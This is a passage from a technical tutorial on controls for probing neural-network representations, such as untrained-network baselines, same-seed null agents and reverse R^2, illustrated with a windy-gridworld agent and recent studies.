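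All 140 agents come from VPT, so even the fully re-randomised ones share a pretrained core. Several attention heads with known roles in VPT kept those roles after fine-tuning, though how strongly they attended to the same important frame varied a good deal. Behaviour outside the training tasks varied more. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%, although the agents were similarly capable on their training tasks. A probe for something the pretrained heads already compute might well give similar results across all the agents, while a probe for something that fine-tuning added might not.

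We can fit this into the first-order picture by adding a term. The change in weights during one run in environment A is

$$\Delta_A = \Delta_g + \delta_A + \nu_A ,$$

where $\nu_A$ is the part that comes from the accidents of that run, such as the data order, the agent's exploration or the rounding on a particular machine. The difference between two agents with the same $\theta_0$ then becomes

$$h_A(x) - h_B(x) \approx J_0(x)\,(\delta_A - \delta_B) + J_0(x)\,(\nu_A - \nu_B).$$

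The shared start still removes $h_0$ and the generic drift, but not the accidents of training, which may be as large as the effect of the environment. An agent that learns by acting may be especially exposed to these accidents, because a small difference in its weights leads it to take a different action, which gives it different observations to learn from, and its weights then differ further.

### What has to be measured

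The evidence does not support a general rule that a shared $\theta_0$ keeps trained networks alike, or that training erases the resemblance. Even within one study, the advantage of shared initial weights appeared in Pythia but not in OLMo. An experimenter with a wind grid therefore has to measure each term for these agents and this training procedure, which takes two measurements in addition to the untrained and null controls.

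The first check is how much of $h_0$, the untrained network's memory, remains after training. The researcher replays the recorded histories through the untrained and trained networks and correlates each memory unit's values before and after training. As a baseline for unrelated networks, they also correlate the trained network with an untrained network from another seed. This follows the logic of Li and colleagues' test but keeps the size of the correlation, which a p-value doesn't show. If the trained network is no closer to its own starting point than to the other untrained network, inherited structure is unlikely to explain much of what a probe finds in it, though the check could miss inherited structure if training has mixed the units together.

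Measuring how much agents differ by chance requires training two agents in the same windy grid from the same $\theta_0$, with different seeds for exploration and data order. Suppose a probe scores 70% on one of them, 62% on the other and 60% on an agent trained in still air. The two agents trained in identical wind differ by eight points, so the ten-point gap between the first and the last is weak evidence of an effect of the wind. An experiment with only one agent per environment would have missed the eight-point gap, which arose even though both agents started from the same weights.

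## Probing the untrained network first

The easiest control for a probing result is to fit the same probe to the network at its initial weights $\theta_0$. If the wind is as decodable there as it is after training, training did not put it in the agent's memory, even if the trained agent's probe score is far above chance. In several recent studies, this control has overturned the obvious interpretation of a result. It is easy to skip because an agent that can't yet cross the grid seems unlikely to have inferred the wind.

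### The procedure

For the wind agent, the steps are:

1. Save $\theta_0$ to a file before the first update, and start training from that file.
2. After training, let the agent cross the grid for a few thousand episodes and record every observation, move and wind direction.
3. Feed these recorded histories through the trained network and through the network at $\theta_0$, and store the memory vector $h_t$ of each at the same steps.
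4. Fit one probe to each set of memory vectors, with the same split by whole episodes, the same kind of probe and the same search over the probe's settings.
5. Report both scores, the score of the position-only baseline, and the gap between the two networks with its spread over several splits.

Shared histories matter even more here than between two trained agents, because an untrained agent choosing its own actions would mostly wander near the left edge. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, also used shared histories to compare recurrent networks at different stages of training on gambling tasks. Every network received the stream of actions and rewards that the fully trained one had generated.

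Replaying the trained agent's histories through the untrained network can understate the effect of training. A trained agent that aims into the wind to offset drift reveals the wind through its moves, and the untrained network receives those moves as input. The score at $\theta_0$ then includes information that exists only because training worked, which narrows the gap between the trained and untrained scores. A second set of histories, from a scripted walker that ignores the wind, avoids this problem.

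Tuning the probe separately for each network can matter as much as giving both networks the same inputs. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew synthetic scenes and probed a pretrained image network, DINOv3, for the positions of the people and animals in them. They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The pretrained network scored 0.88 and the same architecture with random weights scored 0.33. But they had fixed in advance how strongly the probe was penalised for large weights. The random network's activations varied less, so its probe needed larger weights and the penalty hurt it more. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network's score rose to 0.66. Reusing probe settings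 tuned on the trained network will therefore tend to make the gap between the two networks look too large.

The control should use the saved $\theta_0$ and not a fresh random draw $\theta_0'$ whenever the aim is to compare a trained agent with its own start. Write $s(\theta)$ for the probe's score on a network with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_T$ for the trained weights. Then

$$s(\theta_T) - s(\theta_0') = \big[s(\theta_T) - s(\theta_0)\big] + \big[s(\theta_0) - s(\theta_0')\big].$$

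The gap between a trained agent's probe score and that of a freshly initialised network combines the effect of training with the chance difference between two initialisations. Suppose the trained agent scores 60%, its own initial weights $\theta_0$ score 58%, and a fresh initialisation scores 49%. Training accounts for only two of the eleven points between the trained agent and the fresh initialisation, and the other nine come from the initialisations. If five agents trained in five environments all started from this $\theta_0$, the same nine points would inflate all five gaps, and their agreement would look like replication. Measuring inherited structure also requires the saved initial weights, because the trained and untrained networks must be compared unit by unit.

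Fresh random initialisations are still worth probing alongside the saved weights. They show what networks of this architecture usually contain before training, and their spread shows how unusual $\theta_0$ is. Some public models are released with their initial weights. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the published step-0 checkpoints of the Pythia language models as its baseline. Nadaf's examination of the released Qwen checkpoint before any bad fine-tuning was also an untrained control in this sense. Comparing it with a randomly initialised network would instead have shown what pretraining had added.

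### Why random networks decode so much

A variable that is not linearly decodable from the inputs often becomes so after a random layer. The smallest example is exclusive or (XOR), which has two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a linear probe $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ gave positive scores to (0,1) and (1,0) and negative scores to (0,0) and (1,1). Adding the two positive scores gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and adding the two negative ones gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$. These can't both be true, so no such probe exists.

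Now put one layer of two units between the inputs and the probe. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

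The last column is XOR, and it is a linear function of the two activations.

The weights in this layer were chosen deliberately, but random weights usually work too. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and each class lies on one diagonal. The diagonals cross in the middle, so no straight line separates the classes. The unit $h_2$ is zero at three corners and positive at the fourth, which lifts that corner out of the plane. The diagonals then no longer meet, and a plane can separate them. Any unit that is on at some corners and off at others bends the square in a similar way. If a unit's two weights and its constant are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the unit does this about 45% of the time. The chance that a layer of 20 such units has none that bend the square is below one in 100,000. The remaining units keep the original coordinates available to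 the probe.

A wide random layer computes hundreds of arbitrary nonlinear functions of the input, and a linear probe only has to find a useful combination of them. Kutluozen and colleagues restate a classical result that, with enough random features, a linear readout can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions of the input as closely as one likes. In a simulation, they passed points from a square through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network, and probed for the points' two coordinates. Probes on the untrained network reached an $R^2$ close to 1 once it was about 100 units wide, as good as probes on a network they had trained for the purpose.

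The result holds in the limit of many features, and real networks can fall well short of it. DINOv3 has 768 activations, far more than the simulation needed, but a properly tuned probe still decoded the positions of the small animals much worse from the network with random weights than from the pretrained one. The variable also has to be a function of the input, because a random layer can rearrange the information in the input but can't add any.

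### How an untrained memory keeps its history

In a recurrent network the input includes the past. The simplest case is a linear memory with random matrices $W$ and $U$ and an empty start:

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + U o_t = U o_t + W U o_{t-1} + W^2 U o_{t-2} + \dots$$

The sum still contains every past observation, each multiplied by a different power of $W$ depending on its age. With enough units, a linear probe can therefore tell a position three steps old from one five steps old. If $W$ shrinks vectors by 10% per step, an observation from six steps ago keeps about 53% of its original size, and one from thirty steps ago keeps about 4%.

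This is nearly all a probe needs to find the wind. Away from the edges of the grid, the agent's motion is the sum of its moves and the wind's pushes, so the total push over the last six steps is

$$\sum_{s=t-6}^{t-1} u_s = x_t - x_{t-6} - \sum_{s=t-6}^{t-1} a_s .$$

The formula is linear, and the agent has observed every term on its right-hand side. The wind blows on one step in three, so it has blown at least once in six steps with probability $1 - (2/3)^6$, or about 91%. A linear probe on a random memory that kept the last seven observations intact could therefore identify the wind about nine times in ten. Nonlinear units and fading will lower that figure, by an amount that depends on the network. But if a probe on an agent's trained memory is 70% accurate, it may well have been that accurate before training.

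Mikulik and colleagues found this effect in a study on another topic. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. For each task they could compute the optimal player exactly, including what it has to remember. If the machines pay either one or nothing, for example, it only needs to remember the number of wins and losses on each. They then trained a small nonlinear network to translate between the optimal player's memory and the trained network's, and measured the error. In the bandit tasks, the error was often no larger for the untrained network than for the trained one.

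Mikulik and colleagues hypothesise a "reservoir effect": a large untrained recurrent network probably sends each input history along its own path through memory space. On this account, the network has 512 numbers to store 20 steps of play, so it keeps a record with more detail than necessary, from which a translator can work out the wins and losses. Their criterion also required the outputs to match after translation, and they report that the untrained networks do not share the optimal player's computational structure. Probing studies usually run only the equivalent of the first test.

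The translator had three hidden layers, so this result shows what information the memory holds but gives little evidence about whether it is linearly decodable. For linear evidence in a random recurrent memory, the cue world of Malegaonkar and colleagues is a closer match to the wind grid, with its scores of 0.94 to 1.00.

### Molecules, moving discs and brain recordings

Three studies from 2026 ran the control on large networks. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) examined a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and was trained with a standard drug-likeness score as its reward. Linear probes for eleven properties were fitted to the network's 256 activations for each of 32,054 molecules. Several results looked impressive, such as an $R^2$ of 0.996 for molecular size and perfect detection of halogen atoms. With shuffled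 labels, the probes for yes-or-no properties fell to chance.

They then repeated everything on the same architecture with random weights. Probes for drug-likeness, the property that training had rewarded, scored 0.581 on the untrained network and 0.586 on the trained one. Training improved the score by at most 0.036 on any property, and the untrained network scored slightly higher on size. Each property is a fixed function of the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input, so the random-features argument applies directly. The trained network generates good molecules and the untrained one can't, but the probes did not detect what makes the difference.

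This study also shows the problem with losing $\theta_0$. A S and colleagues no longer had the trained checkpoint, only activations extracted from it, and they compared these with a single fresh random draw. The 0.016 spread they report for the untrained score comes from refitting the probe on different splits, so it leaves out variation between draws. With gaps this small, a different draw is unlikely to support the claim that training taught the network drug-likeness, but it could easily change the sign of the smaller differences.

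Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained transformers to predict the next observation in two invented worlds. In one, Rayworld, two discs drift at constant speed in front of an observer who sees only a one-dimensional strip of 128 pixels. They then probed the activations for the position and velocity of both discs. Linear probes scored about 0.85 to 0.91 on the trained models, on a scale equivalent to $R^2$, and at most 0.38 on the raw strips. This gap suggests that training built a representation of the scene, but with a one-hidden-layer probe, a randomly initialised model scored within 0.03 of the trained one in every version of Rayworld but one.

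Training helped only in a version where discs vanish for up to 12 frames, so the model has to keep track of a hidden disc's position. This suggests looking in other tasks for an effect of training on variables that the network has to maintain or work out over time because the current input doesn't reveal them. A probe with a hidden layer can do some of the extraction itself, so training may have made the positions easier to read linearly even if the trained and untrained networks tie under that probe.

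The third study found a gap in favour of random weights. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested networks pretrained on large collections of EEG, the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. The largest, REVE, had trained on more than 60,000 hours of recordings. Zare compared the pretrained weights of REVE and a much smaller network, BIOT, with random weights in the same architectures, using linear or other simple probes on identical data. The scores in the table are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

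| Network and diagnosis to decode | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| REVE: seizure or no seizure | 0.793 | 0.691 |
| REVE: Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.767 | 0.574 |
| REVE: normal, mildly impaired or demented | 0.570 | 0.667 |
| BIOT: Alzheimer's or healthy | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| BIOT: Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.687 | 0.633 |

In the third row, from 1,187 recordings at a Korean hospital, the random network beat the pretrained one by nine to ten points in each of three paired runs. The runs used the same recordings, so they are not independent confirmations. Unlike the data for the other tasks, these recordings were not amplitude-normalised, which may have put the pretrained weights at a particular disadvantage. Zare concludes only that the value of pretraining depends on the task. Simple hand-designed measures of the signal scored 0.734 and beat both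 versions of REVE.

A negative gap is a real finding, because training can discard information that a random network would have let through. Reporting only the pretrained score of 0.570 would have falsely suggested that pretraining captured a little of this information. Three random draws scored almost the same on the seizure task (0.691, 0.696 and 0.687), so for a network with 69 million weights, using a saved starting point would probably have led to the same conclusions. Differences between draws have less room to average out in an agent with 128 memory units.

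### Where the untrained network fails

Probes can't decode every variable from an untrained network, and the failures are consistent with the requirement that the variable be a function of the input. A language model receives each word or word piece as an arbitrary number, and those numbers don't indicate that "dog" and "horse" are alike. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and metals, in the activations of language models. For each concept, they collected 50 example words and looked for activations whose sign, positive or negative, separated those words from the rest of the vocabulary. They counted a concept as found if at least one activation did this with a score of 0.75 or more.

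The study found all or nearly all of the concepts in trained versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. In randomly initialised versions, it found none in Qwen or Gemma and eleven in Mistral. The average scores differed less starkly, at 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones, but the 0.75 cut-off makes the difference look almost all-or-nothing. The study used one random seed per model. Its method counts matching signs instead of fitting weights, so an ordinary fitted probe might have recovered a little more from the random models.

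He and colleagues also found categories that were absent before training and present after it. In the smallest Pythia model they studied, they trained probes on the readout matrix, which holds one row of weights for every word or word piece the model can output. The probes sorted the rows into 35 dictionary categories, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy was 0.499 at step 0, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.874 at the end of training. Because accuracy was about chance at step 0, the final score does show that training put the categories there.

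### Checks on the probe and checks on the network

The shuffled-label test and the untrained control check different things, so a result can pass one and fail the other. Zare probed the BIOT network to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. When Zare shuffled the diagnoses among the participants 100 times and refitted the probe each time, the score averaged 0.503, so the score of 0.836 with the true diagnoses reflects a real link between the activations and the diagnosis. But the same network with random weights scored 0.835, so the probe detected no benefit from pretraining.

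Replacing the trained weights with $\theta_0$, while keeping the probe's task the same, tests whether the score depends on training. If the score does not drop, the architecture, the initial weights and the input were enough to produce it. Shuffling the labels instead keeps the trained network and changes the task. A high score on shuffled labels means that the probe is flexible enough to memorise, or that information has leaked between the fitting and test sets.

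Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for probes of grammar, are a stricter version of the shuffled-label test. They gave each word a random label and kept that label every time the word appeared, so a probe can do well on held-out sentences only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The usual preference for linear probes is based on this measure.

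Researchers had long been puzzled that pretrained language models often did hardly better on grammar probes than random networks of the same architecture. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) show in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* that memorisation can distort the untrained control too. They counted how many items in 17 standard test sets also occurred in the training data, always with the same label. In a widely used part-of-speech set, 97% did. A random network still gives each word a recognisable vector, so its probe can learn a lookup table from words to labels.

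After the repeated items were removed, a linear probe on pretrained BERT lost 12% of its accuracy on a task of dividing sentences into phrases, and one on a random BERT lost 25%. The random networks lost more in 11 of the 17 datasets. Repeated items in the test data therefore partly explained why untrained networks had matched trained ones. In the wind grid, the same short recorded history can also appear in both the fitting set and the test set, and removing the repeats takes a few lines of code.

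### Predicting the activations from the variable

Even with clean data and equal tuning, a trained and an untrained network can tie while differing greatly inside. Kutluozen and colleagues propose a second measurement for this situation, which runs the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the variable $z$ from the activations $h$. Reverse $R^2$ is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of $z$ can predict:

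$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - (Az + \mu)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2},$$

where regression chooses the matrix $A$ and the vector $\mu$ to make the error as small as possible. For a variable with four categories, such as the wind, this is the share of the memory's variance that lies between the four average memory vectors.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose the memory vectors have a total variance of 100, and the wind accounts for 2 of it along directions in which nothing else varies. An ordinary probe can predict the wind almost perfectly from those directions, while the reverse $R^2$ is 0.02. This is typical of random features, which spread a variable thinly among many unrelated nonlinear functions. In the simulation with points from a square, ordinary $R^2$ was close to 1 for both trained and untrained networks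 at a width of 1,024 units. Reverse $R^2$ levelled off at about 0.2 for the untrained network and was 0.99 for one trained with a strong penalty on large weights. It was 0.78 for a network trained without the penalty, so the measure also depends on how the network was trained.

The gap also appears in real networks, though it is less dramatic. In the synthetic scenes, DINOv3's reverse $R^2$ was 0.18, against 0.02 for random weights. Low values are expected, since twelve positions can't account for all the variance in a general-purpose image network. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide by a ceiling, the share of variance in the network's $n$ strongest directions, where $n$ is the number of independent variables. In one of the two drawing styles they used, the pretrained network reached 35% of its ceiling and the random one 5%.

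Reverse $R^2$ isn't always higher for the trained network. On two benchmarks of simple shapes and objects, probes decoded the variables better from the pretrained networks than from the random ones, but the pretrained networks had lower reverse $R^2$. This was because the random networks' activations varied mostly along a few directions, and some of the variables happened to lie along them. Among three sizes of DINOv3, positions could be decoded better from the larger models but accounted for a smaller share of their variance. A low value therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the variable. The agent's memory also has to hold its position and progress, so the wind may take up only a small part of it. Reverse $R^2$ is most useful alongside the ordinary gap, for the same network at $\theta_0$ and after training.

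### Ceilings, and training of any kind

When the trained and untrained networks both score near the maximum, comparing them can't show a difference even if there is one. Brodjian and colleagues report an extreme case in their second world, the board game Othello, where they trained models on lists of moves and probed for the colour of the disc on each cell. They also trained models on variants with simpler rules, including one in which discs never flip and a disc's colour depends only on the cell it occupies. Every probe on that variant scored 1.000, including probes on random weights. Training had clearly had some effect, since the models predicted legal moves well, but the probe scores couldn't show it.

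They also edited the activations so that a linear probe would output a different colour for one disc. Linear probes scored almost equally well on the two trained models, with 0.975 for standard Othello and a perfect score for the variant without flips. The edit moved the standard Othello model's predictions most of the way to what the edited board required, but it hardly changed the other model's predictions.

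When a probe on the untrained network scores perfectly or nearly so, the practical remedy is to make the probe's task harder until that score drops. For the wind agent, one can fit the probe on fewer episodes or score it only on the first few steps. One can also replay histories in which the wind stops halfway and probe for its direction ten steps later. By then the untrained network's memory of the wind will have faded, but a network trained to remember the wind may still retain it. This last test puts the trained network in conditions it did not learn in, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success. If scores are high but not perfect, error rates are more informative than accuracies, because a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the errors.

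Even if a probe does clearly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, training in wind may not be the cause. Suppose a probe decodes the wind with 45% accuracy at $\theta_0$ and 70% after training, on the same histories with equal tuning, over many splits. Training in wind could have added the 25 points, but so could training in any grid. Telling these explanations apart requires a null agent, trained from the same $\theta_0$ in still air and probed on the same windy histories.

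## Training a null agent from the same initial weights

The null agent starts from the same initial weights $\theta_0$ as the wind agent and learns to cross the same grid in still air. If a probe decodes the wind equally well from both agents' memories, then training with wind made the wind no more decodable than training without it.

The same comparison matters for language models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fine-tuned pairs of language models, one on correct answers and its twin on plausible wrong ones, to test whether the dishonest model could be identified from its activations. Fine-tuning left a substantial signature in the activations in both cases. A classifier that distinguishes the dishonest model from the original checkpoint may therefore be detecting only the fine-tuning, so the comparison must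 include the honest twin.

### Building the twin

1. Save $\theta_0$ to a file, load the file into both agents, and check that the loaded weights are identical.
2. Run both agents with one program. In the null environment, set the wind's push $u_t$ to zero and leave everything else alone.
3. Keep the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, reward and number of updates the same.
4. Give each source of randomness its own generator, with the same seeds for both agents.
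5. Record one set of histories in the windy grid and replay it through the untrained network, the null agent and the wind agent.
6. Fit a probe to each network's memory vectors, as for the untrained control, and compare the scores.

Comparing hashes is a convenient way to do the check in the first step. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes if any bit of the file does. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) used hashes to build twin training runs of a language model that differed only in a single passage, inserted into one row of one batch at step 200 of 9,536. The hashes of the weights at step 199 matched within each pair and across two machines. A null agent diverges from its twin at the first update, so the hashes to compare are those of the initial weights $\theta_0$.

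The random streams need more care than the weights. An episode may end a step earlier in still air than in wind, and if each run uses a single generator for everything, the two runs then draw different random numbers for the rest of training. Giving each episode its own seed avoids this, so episode 5,000 starts in the same cell for both agents. The null environment should also draw a wind direction and then ignore it, because skipping the draw shifts every later one. Exploration can't stay matched in any useful sense, since the same random number produces different moves once the policies differ.

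Published twins are often less closely matched. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly all its misalignment-inducing fine-tuning sets with control sets that have the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. The control runs also use a different seed for the weights that fine-tuning adds, so the difference between twins includes any effect of the seed.

### What the subtraction removes

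To first order, subtracting one agent from the other removes what they share, inherited structure and generic drift, and leaves the part specific to the wind plus random differences between the two runs. The inherited structure can be substantial. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* found that some untrained recurrent networks already had representations that partly resembled beliefs, meaning the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden state of the world.

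"Specific to the wind" covers more than tracking the wind's direction. The wind pushes the agent into rows that the null agent seldom visits, lengthens some episodes and makes the agent practise recovering from a bad position. Any of these might improve the memory's record of recent positions and so raise the probe's score. Separating these effects requires a different null environment.

### Probing for a wind that the null agent never met

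The still-air grid has no wind direction, so a researcher who records the null agent there has no labels to fit a probe to. Assigning a random direction to each episode doesn't help, because the label would have no effect on what the agent observed. The probe would score 0.25, and the wind agent would look impressive by comparison even if it had learned nothing from training in wind.

Both agents have to process the same recorded observations from the windy world. The recording must include the moves, because the wind cannot be identified without them. During the replay, each network receives the recorded position and last move, and the program ignores the move the network would have chosen.

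The recorded path should come from a neutral walker, as for the untrained control, rather than from the wind agent, which was trained on its own paths. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* used a random policy, designed to cover the possible states broadly, to record 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per environment, and gave every model the same recorded actions. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fed the moves of one partly skilled agent to all the others.

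Replaying recordings is a problem mainly for the null agent, whose position changed only when it moved during training. In the recordings, the wind sometimes shifts the position by a cell as well. The null agent's memory may respond erratically to these jumps, which would make the wind harder to decode and inflate the apparent effect of the windy environment. Alternatively, a jump that the network never learned to handle might leave an unusually large trace in its memory, which would make the wind easier to decode and the effect look smaller.

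There is some evidence on how much unfamiliar histories matter. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how much information a recurrent agent's memory carried about the hidden state of its world. This information grew during training even on histories from a fully random policy, but the memory held less of it when the histories were more random. Liu and Borisyuk warn that fixed inputs can weaken an agent's representations and hide some of them entirely.

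A researcher can check for this by probing both agents for something they both needed in training, such as the agent's position two steps earlier. If a probe reads that position correctly from the null agent's memory 95% of the time on still-air recordings and 93% on windy ones, the jumps have done little harm, and a low wind score is informative. If accuracy on the windy recordings falls to 60%, the jumps have disrupted the null agent's memory, and its wind score mostly reflects that. A null agent that experienced pushes in training would be a better comparison.

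### Choosing the null environment

| Null environment | Version in the wind grid | What the gap to the wind agent isolates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable absent | Still air | Everything that follows from having a wind, including the pushes themselves | The pushes in the recordings are new to the null agent |
| Present but irrelevant to reward | The wind blows, but the agent earns its reward by alternating between two moves, wherever it ends up | The need to use the wind | The two agents learn different skills |
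| Re-drawn at every step | Equally frequent pushes, each in a fresh random direction | The persistence that makes a direction worth inferring | The agent has a reason to forget old pushes |
| Reward replaced by noise | The usual windy grid with random payoffs | The information that the reward carries about good crossings | The agent may never learn to cross |

Training the null agent in still air is the simplest option and gives the broadest gap. This comparison can support a claim such as "training in a windy grid makes the wind more decodable", but not the stronger claim that the agent learned to infer a lasting direction.

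Lambrechts and colleagues studied irrelevant variables inside a single agent. They added randomly drifting quantities to a maze and a mountain-walking task. The agent observed these quantities imperfectly, and they did not affect the reward. During training, the agent's memory came to hold more information about the relevant part of the world and less about the irrelevant part. With four irrelevant quantities in the maze, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant variables at the end of training, because there was more to know about them. A variable can therefore remain highly decodable even when the agent has no use for it. Putting both kinds of variable in one world avoids a second training run, but some variables are easier for any network to record than others, so a separate null agent with the same variable is the cleaner test.

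Re-drawing the wind at every step solves most of the unfamiliarity problem. The null agent is then pushed as often as the wind agent, but the direction of one push doesn't predict the next. The recordings are still partly unfamiliar to it, because three pushes in a row always share a direction there but do so only one time in sixteen in its own world. Training may also teach this agent to discard old pushes, which an agent trained in still air has no particular reason to do. Its wind score can then fall below that of the untrained network, and the gap between it and the wind agent would partly measure forgetting. Comparing its score with the score at $\theta_0$ shows whether this has happened.

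Replacing the reward with noise can change a network a great deal, even though it seems like the most neutral choice. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model's accuracy on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that, in a controlled sandbox, random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the model's outputs more random and caused a catastrophic loss of ability.

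How much a null agent improves depends partly on its starting weights. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its broad pretraining and one from slightly later, when it had begun to train on more task-focused text. Both were trained on the same stored answers to arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards and the same starting values for the weights that training would change. On one set of answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. A noise-reward null therefore measures the effect of this kind of training on the particular $\theta_0$, and for a pretrained model that effect may include most of the improvement in the task.

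A wind agent that starts from random weights and trains on random payoffs would probably keep wandering near the left edge and never learn the generic skills that the null agent is meant to share with the trained one.

Because only the reward changes, the null agent can train on the wind agent's recorded experience, which has the advantage of ruling out differences in behaviour as a cause. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such pairs, in which an active agent acts and a passive one learns only from the active agent's data. In one version, both have identical weights when they separate. Passive agents have difficulty learning, so a passive null may lag behind for that reason alone.

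### Splitting the probe score

Suppose the same probe, on the same windy recordings, gives the following invented scores: 0.25 for chance, 0.52 for the untrained network, 0.61 for the null agent trained in still air, and 0.83 for the wind agent. The score above chance splits into three parts:

$$0.83 - 0.25 = \underbrace{(0.52 - 0.25)}_{0.27\ \text{untrained}} + \underbrace{(0.61 - 0.52)}_{0.09\ \text{generic training}} + \underbrace{(0.83 - 0.61)}_{0.22\ \text{environment-driven}} .$$

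The initial weights and the architecture, applied to the recorded inputs, account for 0.27. The position-only baseline measures the part of that which comes from the agent's position alone. Learning to cross a still grid adds 0.09. The remaining 0.22 is the estimate of environment-driven encoding, well under half of the 0.58 that would have been attributed to training in a comparison with chance.

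The three parts add up by construction because the intermediate scores cancel, but they aren't necessarily independent contributions. Generic training adds 0.09 in a still world, and it may add a different amount inside the wind agent. An agent might need a better record of recent positions to learn about the wind at all. In that case, the 0.22 includes the joint effect of generic training and learning about the wind, and this design can't divide it further.

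The shares also depend on the scale used to express a probe's success, such as accuracy, the share of the remaining errors that each step removes, or the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for an accuracy $p$.

| Step | Gain in accuracy | Share of remaining errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to untrained | 0.27 | 36% | 1.18 |
| Untrained to null agent | 0.09 | 19% | 0.37 |
| Null agent to wind agent | 0.22 | 56% | 1.14 |

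Measured by accuracy, the largest part of the probe's score was there before training. Training in the wind removed the largest share of the remaining errors, and in log-odds the two contributions are almost equal. Each step acts on the errors left by the previous one, so the fractions left multiply: $0.75 \times 0.64 \times 0.81 \times 0.44 \approx 0.17$, the wind agent's error rate. Reporting all four raw scores lets readers choose their own scale.

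The accuracy gap between the agents shrinks near the ceiling, whatever their networks contain. The ceiling for the wind is below 1 because the wind may not have blown yet. Away from the edges, an ideal reader of the record knows the direction after three steps if the wind has blown at least once, which happens 70% of the time, and otherwise has to guess. The best possible score is therefore about 0.78 after three steps, and it rises to about 0.93 after six. If the null agent scores 0.74 at step 3 and the wind agent 0.77, the gap is only 0.03, but the avoidable error is about 0.04 for the null agent and about 0.01 for the wind agent.

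The training part of the split can be negative. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence in Active Inference* (Pae, 2026) measured how much information an agent's slow-changing memory, taken as a whole, carries about its own future. Under the same replay protocol, untrained networks averaged 2.98 and 30 trained agents averaged 1.42, so training lowered the measure. The untrained networks had fresh random weights rather than the trained agents' initial weights, but this is unlikely to account for the result, given the size of the difference and the number of agents.

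Subtracting scores can also hide a difference, because the null agent and the wind agent might both score 0.70 while getting different episodes right. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a method that would reveal this. It fits one probe to a baseline representation joined to the representation under study and another to the baseline alone, then takes the difference in performance. With the null agent's memory as the baseline, a joint score of 0.80 would show that the wind agent's memory holds something about the wind that the null agent's lacks. Joining any second network's memory may raise the score a little, so the fair comparison joins the null agent's memory to that of a second null agent.

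### Three published designs

Each of the following studies includes some of the necessary controls and shows the purpose of the others, but none trains a null agent in the full sense.

Liu and Borisyuk trained agents to find an invisible target in a square arena. The agents' input was the distance and colour of the walls along twelve lines of sight. One wall was pink and served as a landmark. It was missing in a fraction $p$ of episodes, which also opened a shortcut. Each agent trained with one fixed $p$, from 0.1 to 0.8. Liu and Borisyuk measured how strongly a unit responded to the landmark by taking the difference between maps of its activity across the arena with the wall present and with it absent.

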